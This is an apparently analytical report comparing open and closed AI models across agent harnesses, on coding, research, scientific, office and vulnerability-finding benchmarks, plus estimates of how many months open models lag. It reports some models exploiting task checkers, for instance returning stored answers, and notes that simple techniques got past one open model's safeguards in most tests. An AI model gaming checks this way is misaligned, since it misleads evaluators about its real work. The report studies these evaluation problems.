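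The largest change in score in the paper came from how the harness delivered the model's answer. In a bare setup, GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw had to write its repair as a patch, a text format that lists the changed lines and their positions. A wrong line number or a missing line ending makes a patch unusable. 69% of the patches could not be applied, and the model solved 19.3% of the tasks. When it could edit the files directly and the test software produced the patch, it solved 71.2%, so an evaluator who saw only the first score would have underestimated the open model by 52 points.

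Zheng and colleagues also found that many of the test environments contained the finished fix in the project's history. Removing these fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points and the open Kimi 2.6's by 5.0, so the leak had widened the closed model's lead by 3 points. They ran each setting only once, but the scores in the table come from the cleaned environments.

### Automatic harness optimisation

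If the best harness depends on the model, developers of open models might have an agent adapt a harness to their model. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness that had only a shell and ran GPT-5.4 in it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. A second agent read the logs and wrote up the cause of each failure. A third edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix. If a prediction proved wrong in the next round, the system reversed that edit.

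After ten rounds and about 32 hours, GPT-5.4's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, above its 71.9% in Codex. Lin and colleagues then ran other models in the finished harness without adapting it further.

| Model | Type | Shell-only harness | Optimised harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | Closed | 69.7 | 77.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open | 51.7 | 61.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Weights unconfirmed | 56.2 | 62.5 | 6.3 |
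| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 36.5 | 41.6 | 5.1 |

The gain carried over to every model, and GPT-5.4's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash shrank from 18.0 to 15.2 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that models with more room to improve benefit more from the harness. But of the three new models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the most room to improve and gained the least.

All these scores come from the same 89 tasks that the agents used to improve the harness. Lessons specific to those tasks would help any model tested on them, so success with other models doesn't rule out overfitting. Lin and colleagues also selected the best version by its score on the same tasks, which favours lucky runs. On SWE-bench Verified, which wasn't used in the optimisation, GPT-5.4 rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, although it used 12% fewer tokens.

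Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the method using separate sets of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks: 45 to improve the harness, 10 to choose a version and 34 to measure the result. The average gain for three closed models was zero. With 34 test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points, but they found no sign of the 7-point gain that Lin and colleagues had reported.

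When no test results were available to guide the agents, optimising the harness lowered the average score from 68.2% to 67.4%. Using the same computing budget to make five attempts with an unchanged harness, then letting the model choose the best, raised the score from 68.2% to 72.3%.

Long games were an exception. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play in a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write new tools for itself as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The stronger model gained twice as many points, so self-made tools might widen a gap between models on this kind of task.

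Optimisation can also produce gains on new problems outside games. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let Claude Code rewrite a harness with access to the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version. With the resulting harness, the open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 48.6% accuracy on three text-classification tasks, up from 40.9% with the best earlier method. The test questions were not used in the optimisation. Another harness raised the scores of five models not used in its design by an average of 4.7 points on 200 olympiad-level maths problems.

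For coding, choosing a better existing harness may be simpler than optimising a weak one. Zheng and colleagues used Meta-Harness to improve GenericAgent, the weakest harness in their comparison, and scored it on the same tasks they had used to optimise it. Even with that advantage, GenericAgent gained only 3 to 7 points and remained 7 to 18 points behind Hermes Agent.

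## Long work tasks: open and closed models in the same harness

Most issues in SWE-bench Verified are short jobs. A harness could matter more when the work lasts for hours, because the agent has more chances to lose track of its plan or spoil a good result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Final Scores* on 36 AI research and development tasks. They ran two closed models and one open model in the same harnesses, one of which was open.

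In each task, the agent receives a program that works but performs poorly, and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. It might have to speed up a sorting routine, or train a small model on one graphics processor (GPU) to solve maths problems that include diagrams. An automated checker scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi-K2.7-Code each ran in Claude Code, OpenCode and its native harness (Kimi Code for Kimi). The table shows scores averaged over three runs per task.

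| Model | Type | Claude Code | Native harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Open | 0.587 | 0.642 | 0.633 |
| Claude's lead over Kimi | | 0.152 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi | | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.044 |

(Claude's OpenCode score is the average of its scores on four kinds of task, weighted by the number of tasks.)

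The ranking is the same in all three harnesses. Kimi, the open model, scores about 0.05 lower in Claude Code than in either of the other two, so Claude Code understates its ability. But OpenCode doesn't close the gap, since Claude's lead there is almost the same as when each model runs in its native harness.

Claude Opus 4.7 also scored about the same in OpenCode as in Claude Code, so its lead on these tasks can't come from anything that Claude Code has and OpenCode lacks.

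Another open model, GLM-5.2, did better than Kimi. It scored 0.682 in Claude Code, only 0.057 behind Claude Opus 4.7 and level with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Replacing Kimi with GLM-5.2 in Claude Code narrows the gap by 0.095, more than the 0.055 from moving Kimi to its native harness. Li and colleagues didn't run GLM-5.2 in the other harnesses, where it might have come even closer to Opus.

### Average runs and best runs

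When only the best of the three runs on each task counts, the gap between Claude and Kimi is instead widest in OpenCode, the open harness. Claude leads by 0.101 there, compared with 0.061 in Claude Code and 0.051 in the native harnesses. OpenCode raised Claude's best results from 0.790 to 0.825, while Kimi's stayed at about 0.73.

Li and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how reliably a model reaches results it is already capable of. Suppose an agent finds a fast sorting method after two hours and then breaks it with a late change. A harness that keeps a task list, reports errors clearly and protects the best version can prevent that loss. The average result across runs rises, but the best run hardly improves because nothing went wrong in it. The researchers based this explanation on reading the logs and didn't test it by switching these features on and off.

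In a test of similar rules in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 revised the instructions and automatic reminders for LongCat-2.0 over four rounds, using three of the tasks. The new rules required the agent to work out what the checker rewards, attempt a larger change when progress stalls, and restore its best version before finishing. On other tasks about speeding up software, the rules raised LongCat-2.0's average score by 0.06 and GPT-5.5's by 0.03, but they gave no clear gain on other kinds of work.

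Kimi's gain of 0.05 is only slightly larger than luck could produce. If scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Kimi's best runs in Claude Code beat its average by 0.142, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 between runs. With three runs on each of 36 tasks, the standard error of the average is 0.17 / √108, or 0.016. Estimating the errors for the other harnesses in the same way gives a 95% margin of about ±0.04 on Kimi's gain. GPT-5.5's gains of 0.014 and 0.019 are well within its margin of about ±0.03. A different set of tasks would add to the uncertainty.

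Which harness narrows the gap also depends on the kind of task. The table shows Claude Opus 4.7's average lead over Kimi on each kind.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Claude Code | Native harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing models | 7 | 0.218 | 0.198 | 0.094 |
| Speeding up software | 15 | 0.163 | 0.054 | 0.103 |
| Puzzles and challenges | 10 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.115 |
| Programs for GPUs | 4 | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.097 |

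The gap between open and closed models is less than half as large in OpenCode as in Claude Code on model development and GPU programs, but roughly twice as large on puzzles. There are so few tasks of each kind that some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Shortcuts may also affect the smaller gaps. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to every task and found that 16 of the 252 exploited the checker, for instance by returning a stored answer instead of computing it. Eight of these came from GPT-5.5. If the checker gave those solutions full credit, part of GPT-5.5's small lead over Kimi comes from exploiting the checker.

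### Scientific data in Claude Code and Codex

The harness had a much larger effect on scientific work. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In one task, the agent must use a large set of measurements on ruthenium oxide catalysts to decide which of five explanations best accounts for differences in their stability. It must also write the analysis program and a report. A grading agent scores the work against criteria written by experts.

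Four of the models ran in both Claude Code and Codex, without internet access.

| Model | Type | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Code minus Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | Probably closed | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

Whether GLM-5.3-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash scores higher depends on the harness. GLM, the open model, leads by 24.9 points in Claude Code but trails by 4.7 in Codex. Neither model ran in its native harness.

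Gemini ran at medium effort and the two open models at maximum, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is better overall. But each model kept the same effort setting in both harnesses, so effort doesn't explain why the order reversed.

The effect of the harness also depends on the field. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 9 points from Claude Code in biology and 20 in chemistry and materials science. Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex in those fields but better in Claude Code in physics. The researchers repeated few of the runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Kimi K3 did better in Claude Code in all three groups of fields, which makes that difference more credible than its size alone would suggest.

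The strongest closed models ran only in their native harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.4 in Codex, and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.3 in Claude Code. Kimi K3 trailed them by 16.6 points in Codex and 9.9 in Claude Code. The grading agent was also GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The researchers hid the models' names from it, but it may still give higher scores to work like its own, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.1-point lead over Claude Opus 5 means little.

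### Claude Opus 4.5 inside and outside its native harness

An older study found that a closed model had a large advantage in its developer's own harness. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in five increasingly difficult steps. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. When the work falls short, a simulated user lists the unmet requirements and the agent tries again.

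The researchers ran six models on 10 of the scenarios in their own harness and in developer kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. These kits provide the agent loop and tools for building new agents.

| Model | Type | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
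| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | Open | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | Open | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Best closed model's lead over the best open one | | 6.9 | 16.9 | 15.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 percentage points in Anthropic's kit, a relative increase of 40%. The paper reports the gain as "20.5%", which is easy to misread as the relative increase. Two of the three open models also gained, GLM-4.6 by 10.6 points (32%) and MiniMax-M2 by 8.6 points (19%). Claude's gain was about twice as large, so the gap widened by 10 points.

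Ten scenarios are too few to make these numbers reliable. If each scenario counts equally, a model could gain 20 points by going from zero to full marks on two of them. The selection also changes the ranking of the open models. In AgencyBench's harness, Kimi K2 Thinking led GLM-4.6 by 17 points on the 10 scenarios but trailed it by 4 on all 32. The best closed model led the best open one by 6.9 points on the 10 scenarios and by 17.9 on all 32, so the small gap in the first column is probably due to which scenarios were selected.

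METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports no comparable advantage for the same Claude model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs models in ReAct, the simplest harness in Starace's study, or in Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one.

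METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the developer's own harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good harnesses would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

METR also checked whether the test was unfair to the native harnesses. It corrected scoring errors that had rejected right answers over extra spaces or line breaks. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. One remaining doubt is that OpenAI's separate GPT-5-Codex model may have been much better at using Codex. In preliminary runs, Claude had done better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each native harness was compared with the stronger of METR's two defaults.

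The two studies may disagree because only AgencyBench simulates a user. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas its own tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. AgencyBench's simulated user gives feedback, which may suit Anthropic's kit better. But AgencyBench's own harness may have been a poor fit for Claude, and with only 10 scenarios, chance could explain much of the difference.

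METR tested no open models, but its result suggests that a plain harness needn't put a closed model at a disadvantage on long tasks. If so, when an open model trails a closed one in such a harness, the closed model's lack of its native tools is no reason to think the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Training a model and its harness together

METR describes Claude Code and Codex as explicitly optimised for their developers' own models. A developer can do this by adjusting the harness to the model, training the model in the harness, or alternating between the two.

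Suppose a harness has an editing tool like `str_replace`, which returns an error if the passage to replace occurs twice, because the request doesn't specify which copy to change. During reinforcement learning in this harness, the model succeeds more often when it quotes a few extra lines to make the passage unique, so training strengthens that habit. The model also learns the tool's exact name, the order of its arguments and the wording of its errors.

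The developer can then check the logs for remaining failures. If the model often misreads one error message, rewriting the message may take less work than training the model further. The developer changes the harness, trains the model in the new version and repeats the process. Li and colleagues cite *Co-Harness*, a method by some of the same researchers for developing a harness and a model's weights together in this way.

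Some of these habits, such as running the tests before finishing, are useful in any harness, but others help only when the tools are similar. A model that has learned to quote unique passages gains nothing from it in a harness that edits files by line number, and it may keep sending requests in the old format. gpt-oss did something similar when it called `apply_patch` in a harness that had no such tool. Publishing a harness doesn't remove the closed model's advantage, because part of the advantage is in the model's parameters.

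Developers of open models can train on a rival's harness as well. They have a commercial reason to, since many programmers already use Claude Code and can easily switch to an open model that works well in it. Developers could also train a model on recordings of a stronger model's successful runs, which would contain the tool names and formats of the harness used.

Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 may have had such training, because both did so well in Anthropic's kit. GPT-5.2 scored 3.9 points lower in that kit than in AgencyBench's harness, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same in both. This fits training for particular tools better than it fits a kit that is better for every model. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher on scientific tasks in Claude Code than in Codex, which also fits training for particular tools.

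The Kimi models fit this explanation less well. Kimi K2 Thinking lost 5.9 points in Anthropic's kit, and Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse in Claude Code than in Kimi Code or OpenCode. Kimi K3, however, did better in Claude Code than in Codex. All of this evidence is indirect, because scores alone can't show which harness a developer used in training.

### Office work in Stirrup

Artificial Analysis, the firm that compared companies hosting gpt-oss, runs a large comparison of open and closed models in one standard harness. It released the harness, *Stirrup* (2025), as free software in December 2025. Stirrup provides web search, code execution and tools for reading and writing documents, and it summarises the history when the input grows too long. The model decides how to work rather than following a fixed sequence of steps.

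Artificial Analysis studied leading agents, including Claude Code, and copied their approach to tools and context, so its harness isn't independent of the closed vendors. Like Epoch AI's standard harness, it may favour models trained on similar tools, whether open or closed.

The main test in Stirrup is GDPval-AA, which uses OpenAI's GDPval collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, the agent is a touring band's sound technician and must draw a one-page stage plan with every microphone, amplifier and monitor in the right place. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts 220 tasks once. Judges compare two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and choose the better submission.

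These choices produce Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the standard formula gives its expected share of wins as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these ratings in late November 2026:

| Model | Type | Rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 1866 | ±26 |
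| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open, but see below | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 1830 | ±27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | Open | 1746 | ±21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 1733 | ±24 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 10 points, which is well within the margins of error. Judges would prefer Claude's work 51% of the time, according to the formula. The best open model has effectively caught up with the best closed one on this test if Kimi K3.1 Pro is open. The finance-exam study counted it as open, but the public release of its weights is less certain than for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is treated as the best open model instead, the gap is 120 points and judges would prefer Claude's work about 67% of the time.

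All of these ratings come from runs in Stirrup, so they measure the gap in a shared open harness but don't measure whether Stirrup narrowed it. Preference-based ratings may also rank a well-presented document above a more accurate one.

The gap is wider on AA-AnalystAgent, a stricter test in the same harness. It has 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, and a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis reports that the earlier Kimi K3, the best open model in that comparison, solved 39%, 15 points behind the best closed model.

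Requiring five correct answers in a row magnifies small differences in reliability. If every question were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that was right 83% of the time would score 0.83⁵, or 39%. To score 54%, a model would need to be right 88% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but a 15-point gap on this test could come from a difference of 5 or 6 points in accuracy on a single attempt.

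## Finding software vulnerabilities with open models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find security flaws in widely used software and build working attacks on them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that defend such software, through Project Glasswing. This restriction gives defenders time as long as attackers can't get similar results elsewhere. It protects much less if an open model in a public harness can match Mythos Preview, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that this had largely happened.

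Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both abilities, and this debate often conflates them. Most of the evidence that open models have caught up is about finding flaws, while most of the evidence that they lag is about exploit development.

### AISLE's test of small models

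Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the security firm AISLE replied that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. He gave them only the function containing the flaw, with some added context, and asked them to assess it. All eight reported the flaw in a single call without tools. At least six were open, and the smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only gpt-oss-120b gave the full explanation, and Qwen3-32B judged the code safe.

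A reader then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with six models, with three runs per model on each version. The models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also the repaired code in 12 of 18. Three of the six, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, called both versions vulnerable every time, so their success on the flawed version is weak evidence that they can tell flawed code from repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run.

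Fort acknowledged that a real search starts from a whole codebase with no hints, and that his results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve in such a search.

### Whole files instead of single functions

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much selecting the code had helped. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave five models either the whole file or just the function containing the flaw, and ran each test eight times. The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding was correct, even if its explanation was incomplete.

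| Model | Type | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Weights unconfirmed | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0 | Unclear | 0 | Unclear |

(DeepSeek R1 described the OpenBSD flaw but could then conclude that the code was safe, and Semgrep's text and tables disagree about its FreeBSD runs.)

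The models put the right flaw first in only 3 of 80 whole-file runs. Recognising a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in a file, let alone in a whole project. But the test, which did not include Mythos Preview, doesn't show that open models are behind, because the closed models failed on whole files almost as often as the open ones. The result is also compatible with Fort's main argument that the system around the model matters most, because a harness can narrow the search.

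In *System Over Model*, Fort answered with nano-analyzer, an open scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model and then reviews each reported flaw over several rounds. Given the whole file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3-32B in one. The harness also seems to have fixed gpt-oss-20b's false alarm. With a bare prompt, the model wrongly flagged the repaired code in all three runs, but with the harness it did not flag it in any of the three.

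AISLE also scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs it reported. This is better evidence than rediscovering a flaw that is already public. However, the model that found the bugs was GPT-5.4-nano, which is small but closed. The scan produced hundreds of findings, and AISLE's staff used coding assistants to review the most promising 30 or 40. Fort does not report rediscovering the harder OpenBSD flaw.

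False alarms were also the main problem for clearbluejar, an outside tester who ran the scanner with open models on local hardware. Adding a checking stage cut them from 30 to 5, and the scanner still reported the real flaw. The model stayed the same, so the gain came from the harness.

AISLE has a commercial reason to favour its conclusion, because it sells a system for finding and repairing flaws and uses its results with cheap models to advertise that system. In a later reply to critics, Fort wrote that AISLE outranked Anthropic in four of eight categories of a Berkeley tally of AI-discovered flaws. The tally is weak evidence about open models, because the totals depend on how much each company spends on searching and AISLE's product uses several models, sometimes including Anthropic's. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it sells closed models. But in earlier work on finding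 flaws, Anthropic gave Claude ordinary analysis tools and no custom harness, so secret tools are unlikely to explain those results.

### Open and closed models in the same harness

In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared open models with Claude Opus in Claude Code. One open model, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. The other open models trailed Opus on the harder test items, but a good harness closed most of the gap.

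GLM-5.1 did better than GLM-5 with the same base model, so the difference comes from post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from general text. Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than architecture. The result only partly supports the tools argument, since GLM-5.1's advantage over GLM-5 comes from its weights, not the harness. Matching Opus is also a lower standard than matching the restricted Mythos Preview.

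Hacktron, a security vendor, published scores for open and closed models in its own bug-finding harness. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and the best open model, DeepSeek V4, scored 69%. GPT-5.5 scored only 49% in Codex, its native harness, so DeepSeek V4 in Hacktron's harness beat it by 20 points. This second comparison matters more for misuse, because an attacker will use whatever combination of model and harness works. However, Hacktron is promoting its harness, and closed models varied widely in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 77%, ahead of DeepSeek V4, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 46%.

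Two other, less detailed reports had similar results. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos says he used IronCurtain, an open framework he wrote, to find previously unknown flaws with Claude models and with the open model GLM-5.1. SRLabs, a security consultancy, found that a small Qwen model on a laptop produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6, but only with the right harness. The number of real flaws among those findings may still differ.

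### Epoch AI's cyber index

The open models' lag is easier to measure for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, scores about as well as the best closed models did 6 to 7 months earlier. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, so by this estimate it matches closed models from early that year, before Mythos Preview.

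The index doesn't settle the AISLE dispute, because most of its tests measure exploit development. Epoch AI found no test of vulnerability detection in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models.

Nor does it compare all models in one harness. The tests allow different tools and help:

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | Access to a simulated network and up to 100 million tokens | Average number of steps completed |
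| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A web application and browsing, but no source code or description of the flaw | Success in a single attempt, averaged |
| ExploitBench | A description of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Share of 16 milestones reached |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | An emulated network | At least one success in 16 attempts |

Epoch AI took these scores from public leaderboards, papers and developers' own reports. If developers test their closed models with more care or larger budgets than outsiders give to open ones, part of the measured lag comes from the difference in set-up. The measurements could also understate the lag, because scores on some older tests are close to the maximum. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), but GLM-5.3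 did worse than Western models on other security tests, and Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated.

### How official evaluators equip open models

Government evaluators come closer to a fair comparison because they give each model the same tools and budget. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the simple ReAct harness, with a budget equivalent to a million tokens per security task. CAISI estimated the open model's score on 285 difficult hacking puzzles at 32%, based on a subset of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so the open model trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points even with a shared open harness.

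CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and checked them by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This rules out a problem with how the model was served, but the model may still have been a poor fit for ReAct.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set looser limits, allowing models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier by July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

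The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model reached step 17 of 32 on that network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. On ExploitBench, the strongest models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. The restriction on Mythos Preview therefore still seemed to offer some protection in July, since the best open model tested couldn't yet achieve the outcome that matters most for an attack.

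A better tool may not fix the remaining weakness. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found that the model knew enough about security but was less reliable than the best closed models over long operations. A harness can improve reliability by keeping notes and checking results. This helped Kimi on AI research tasks but didn't close the gap there.

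GLM-5.3 has since narrowed the gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result for an open model so far, though it still trails the leading models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes it as having strong abilities to build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview does. This description puts the two models in the same class but doesn't show that they are equally good.

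### Under-elicitation

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do. Too little elicitation makes the score too low, and underestimating a dangerous ability is more harmful than overestimating it. AISI did no special tuning for the open models and says it therefore probably underestimated them slightly.

The error can be large. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that rated models by how long the security tasks they can complete would take a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from two million to ten million tokens. Lyptus Research found that this measure had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the increase from a larger budget alone equals about 1.8 doublings, or 10 months of progress. That is more than the lag the study measured for open models, which was also about 5.7 months.

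GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and a larger budget might help closed and open models equally. The gap would then stay the same, but the open model would become more dangerous. The decision about whether a release is safe should therefore be based on the best result anyone can get from the weights, *S(O, H)* with the best available harness *H*, rather than on the gap in a shared harness. That result can keep improving after the release, because users can add tools and train the model further. Iozzo's comparison of GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 suggests that further training may matter more than added tools.

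Price also affects how many attempts users can make. At the prices AISI used, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the same money buys about 70 runs of the open model. Repetition doesn't help a model that always stalls at the same step, but Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10% and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 88%. The simulation leaves out the defenders of real networks, who may notice the failed attempts.

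In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the closed US models ran with their safeguards off so that the test measured their full ability. Ordinary users of those models face filters and monitoring. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from that finding, but AISI also says its tests of open models were largely unimpeded by safeguards. An open model that is half a year behind may therefore already be more useful to someone with bad intentions than a better closed model that refuses.

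An evaluator could measure how quickly a release assessment goes out of date by retesting the same weights in newer harnesses. None of the three official assessments reports such a retest.

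## How many months open models lag behind

Analysts often give the overall gap between open and closed models in months, as Barry does in reporting a 6-to-7-month lag on cyber tests. To compute the lag, they take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days since that model came out.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on 3 December 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September, so the open model was about three months behind. By 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

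The result depends on the day of the count. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, although neither model had changed. (The publication date also settles the earlier doubt about whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open, so the near-tie with Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA stands.)

A lag also changes in steps, because closed models improve in jumps. Any open model that beat every closed model older than Claude Fable 5.1, but not Fable 5.1, would have the same 93-day lag whatever its score. At the edge of a step, a one-point difference in score can change the lag by weeks. Amazon Ergo, the best US open model, scored 323, only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its lag was 177 days.

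The method uses only past results, so it can't predict when an open model will reach 368. It also counts only closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

His figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

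### Epoch AI's average of four months

Epoch AI calculates the lag from its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) still cited that average in its September edition, but reported a gap of only 5 points on 1 September. If 8 points correspond to four months, 5 points would be about two and a half months, which is close to Raschka's figure.

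Mozilla also estimated the lag from METR's time horizons. The best closed models completed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models. Closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or 4.4 months.

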